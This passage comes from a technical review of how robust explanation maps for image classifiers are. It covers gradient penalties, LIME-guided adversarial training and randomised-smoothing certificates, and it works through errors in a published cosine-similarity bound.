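On ImageNette, the large learning rate also raised clean accuracy from 77% to 83% without adding computation to each training step. Training with an explicit gradient penalty reached 84% with similar stability for the plain gradient (0.11), but took about four times as long.

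The attack was weak, however. It could change an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1, measured after rescaling the pixels to a standard deviation of 1. If that change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNette image, each value moves by about 0.003 standard deviations, or roughly a sixth of one level on the scale from 0 to 255. The attack also took only ten steps, with the same settings for every network.

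Random perturbations changed the plain gradient maps of the ResNet50 trained with the large learning rate by 0.15, while the attack changed them by 0.10. If both had the same budget, the attack did not find the worst case. The penalty for changing the output was also too small to ensure that the label stayed the same.

Mehrpanah and colleagues compare against a weak form of adversarial training, with a perturbation budget of only 0.0001 on ImageNette. They report no robust accuracy, so their results don't show whether a large learning rate protects the predicted label. A large learning rate is easy to try, but it needs testing with stronger attacks on both the prediction and the explanation.

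### Using maps to protect the label

Some researchers use explanation maps to make predictions more robust. Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, train on images that they perturb against the gradient of the correct class's logit:

$$x'=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial S_y(x)}{\partial x}\Big)$$

Mangla and colleagues train a network on images perturbed against the gradient of the correct logit. This lowers that logit, so it tends to move the image towards a wrong label. The method resembles FGSM but ignores the other logits. A bounding box or object mask can replace the gradient, which avoids having to compute a perturbation. They report more robust predictions on four datasets, including CIFAR-10.

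Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use LIME to find pixels that a network should rely on less. Their method, attribution-aware refinement, has five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way and compute its LIME maps.
2. Flag features with a high LIME score or a large gradient that a reference ResNet-50 does not support, and features whose LIME scores vary widely between perturbed copies.
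3. Set the flagged features to zero in the training images.
4. Retrain with a penalty on the gradients at the flagged features, and add FGSM images with their correct labels.
5. Compute new LIME maps and repeat.

The attacks targeted only the label:

| Dataset and attack | Before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 54.3% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 22.0% | 50.1% |
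| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.01 | 44.1% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, ε = 0.01 | 23.1% | 42.0% |

Wang and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as minimal but give no number for it. They also don't compare their method with FGSM training alone, so the LIME steps may have contributed little. Their results on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and other corruptions, are puzzling because corrupted images should be harder to classify. Under PGD with ε = 0.01, the refined network's average accuracy was 84.8% on the corrupted images and 71.4% on the originals.

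LIME is central to the training, but the study did not measure explanation maps under attack, so it is evidence only about prediction robustness.

Its theoretical bound on the smallest successful perturbation is also unreliable, because it leaves out the gradients at flagged pixels. Suppose a linear classifier's score is 1 above the decision boundary, with a slope of 1 at one ordinary pixel and 0.01 at each of 1,000 flagged pixels. Under the bound, an attacker must change some pixel by at least 1. But changing every pixel by 0.091 is enough, because the flagged pixels' slopes add up to 10, which brings the total slope to 11.

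### Certified bounds on averaged maps

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate proves that no perturbation within a given size can change an output by more than a stated amount.

The usual technique is randomised smoothing. For labels, it adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and returns the label the network predicts most often. According to *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), this label is guaranteed to stay the same for every perturbation whose Euclidean (ℓ2) length is within a certain radius.

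Wang and Kong applied a similar idea to maps in 2024. They average the map over points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around the image:

$$\bar M(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\|\eta\|_2\le r}\big[M(x+\eta)\big]$$

When an attacker moves the image, the ball moves with it. Points in the overlap of the old and new balls contribute equally to both averages, so only the other points can make a difference. If no individual map is longer than $B$, the average can move by at most

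$$a=B\,\frac{V_U}{V_S},$$

where $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ is the volume that belongs to only one of the two. The theorem then gives a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the averaged maps:

$$\cos\big(\bar M(x),\bar M(x+\delta)\big)\ge T=\frac{\|\bar M(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|\bar M(x)\|^2+a^2}}$$

A larger ball gives more overlap and so a smaller $V_U/V_S$, but it involves the same trade-off as adding more noise in SmoothGrad. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and $r=2$, Wang and Kong report that the similarity of averaged Integrated Gradients maps is at least 0.9 for every perturbation of length up to 0.13.

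However, the proof contains an error. It assumes that the worst change is at right angles to the map. Suppose the averaged map is (5, 0) and can move by 3. A move at right angles gives (5, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.86. A move of (−1.8, 2.4), which also has length 3, gives (3.2, 2.4), with a similarity of only 0.80. The correct limit is

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{a^2}{\|\bar M(x)\|^2}}$$

if $a$ is less than the length of the averaged map, and there is no useful guarantee otherwise. A published limit of 0.9 becomes 0.87, and a limit below 0.71 guarantees nothing. That rules out all the limits Wang and Kong tabulate for perturbations of 0.5 or more on MNIST and ImageNet.

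Another problem is that the similarity of 0.9 reported for CIFAR-10 cannot follow from the theorem. In 3,072 dimensions, two balls of radius 2 whose centres are 0.13 apart share only about 7% of their volume, so $V_U/V_S$ is about 1.87. An average of maps cannot be longer than $B$, so the highest similarity that even the original formula can guarantee is $1/\sqrt{1+1.87^2}\approx0.47$. The reported figure may be higher because the value used for $B$ was too small. With the corrected formula, a similarity of 0.9 is provable only for perturbations of length up to about 0.02, even in the best case. The usual budget of 8/255 per value allows lengths up to 1.74, almost 90 times as large.

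Wang and Kong also attacked the averaged maps on MNIST and found no violations of their published limits in 200,000 attacked images per setting. This suggests, but does not certify, that the maps are more stable than the corrected theorem guarantees.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* certifies individual pixels of an explanation map instead of the similarity of whole maps. It treats the map as a segmentation, which assigns a class to each pixel, and applies randomised smoothing to those classes. Users can then see which parts of the map have a guarantee, which a single cosine similarity doesn't show.

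### Why a certified map is not joint robustness

A guarantee for an averaged map does not apply to the raw map. In the max example, the raw gradients before and after the perturbation have a cosine similarity of 0, while the gradients averaged over noise have a similarity of 0.99. Averaging removes the abrupt change that a user of the raw map would still see.

The guarantee also does not cover the label. For example, no perturbation can change a linear classifier's gradient map, so the averaged map has a perfect certificate, but a perturbation that moves the input across the decision boundary still changes the label.

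A joint certificate would therefore have to cover both the majority label and the smoothed map for that label, each with its own certified radius. The two guarantees would hold together only within the smaller radius, and only for these smoothed outputs, not for the original network's label and raw map. The certificate would also have to allow for sampling error in both outputs, because software estimates the majority vote and the average from a limited number of noisy copies.
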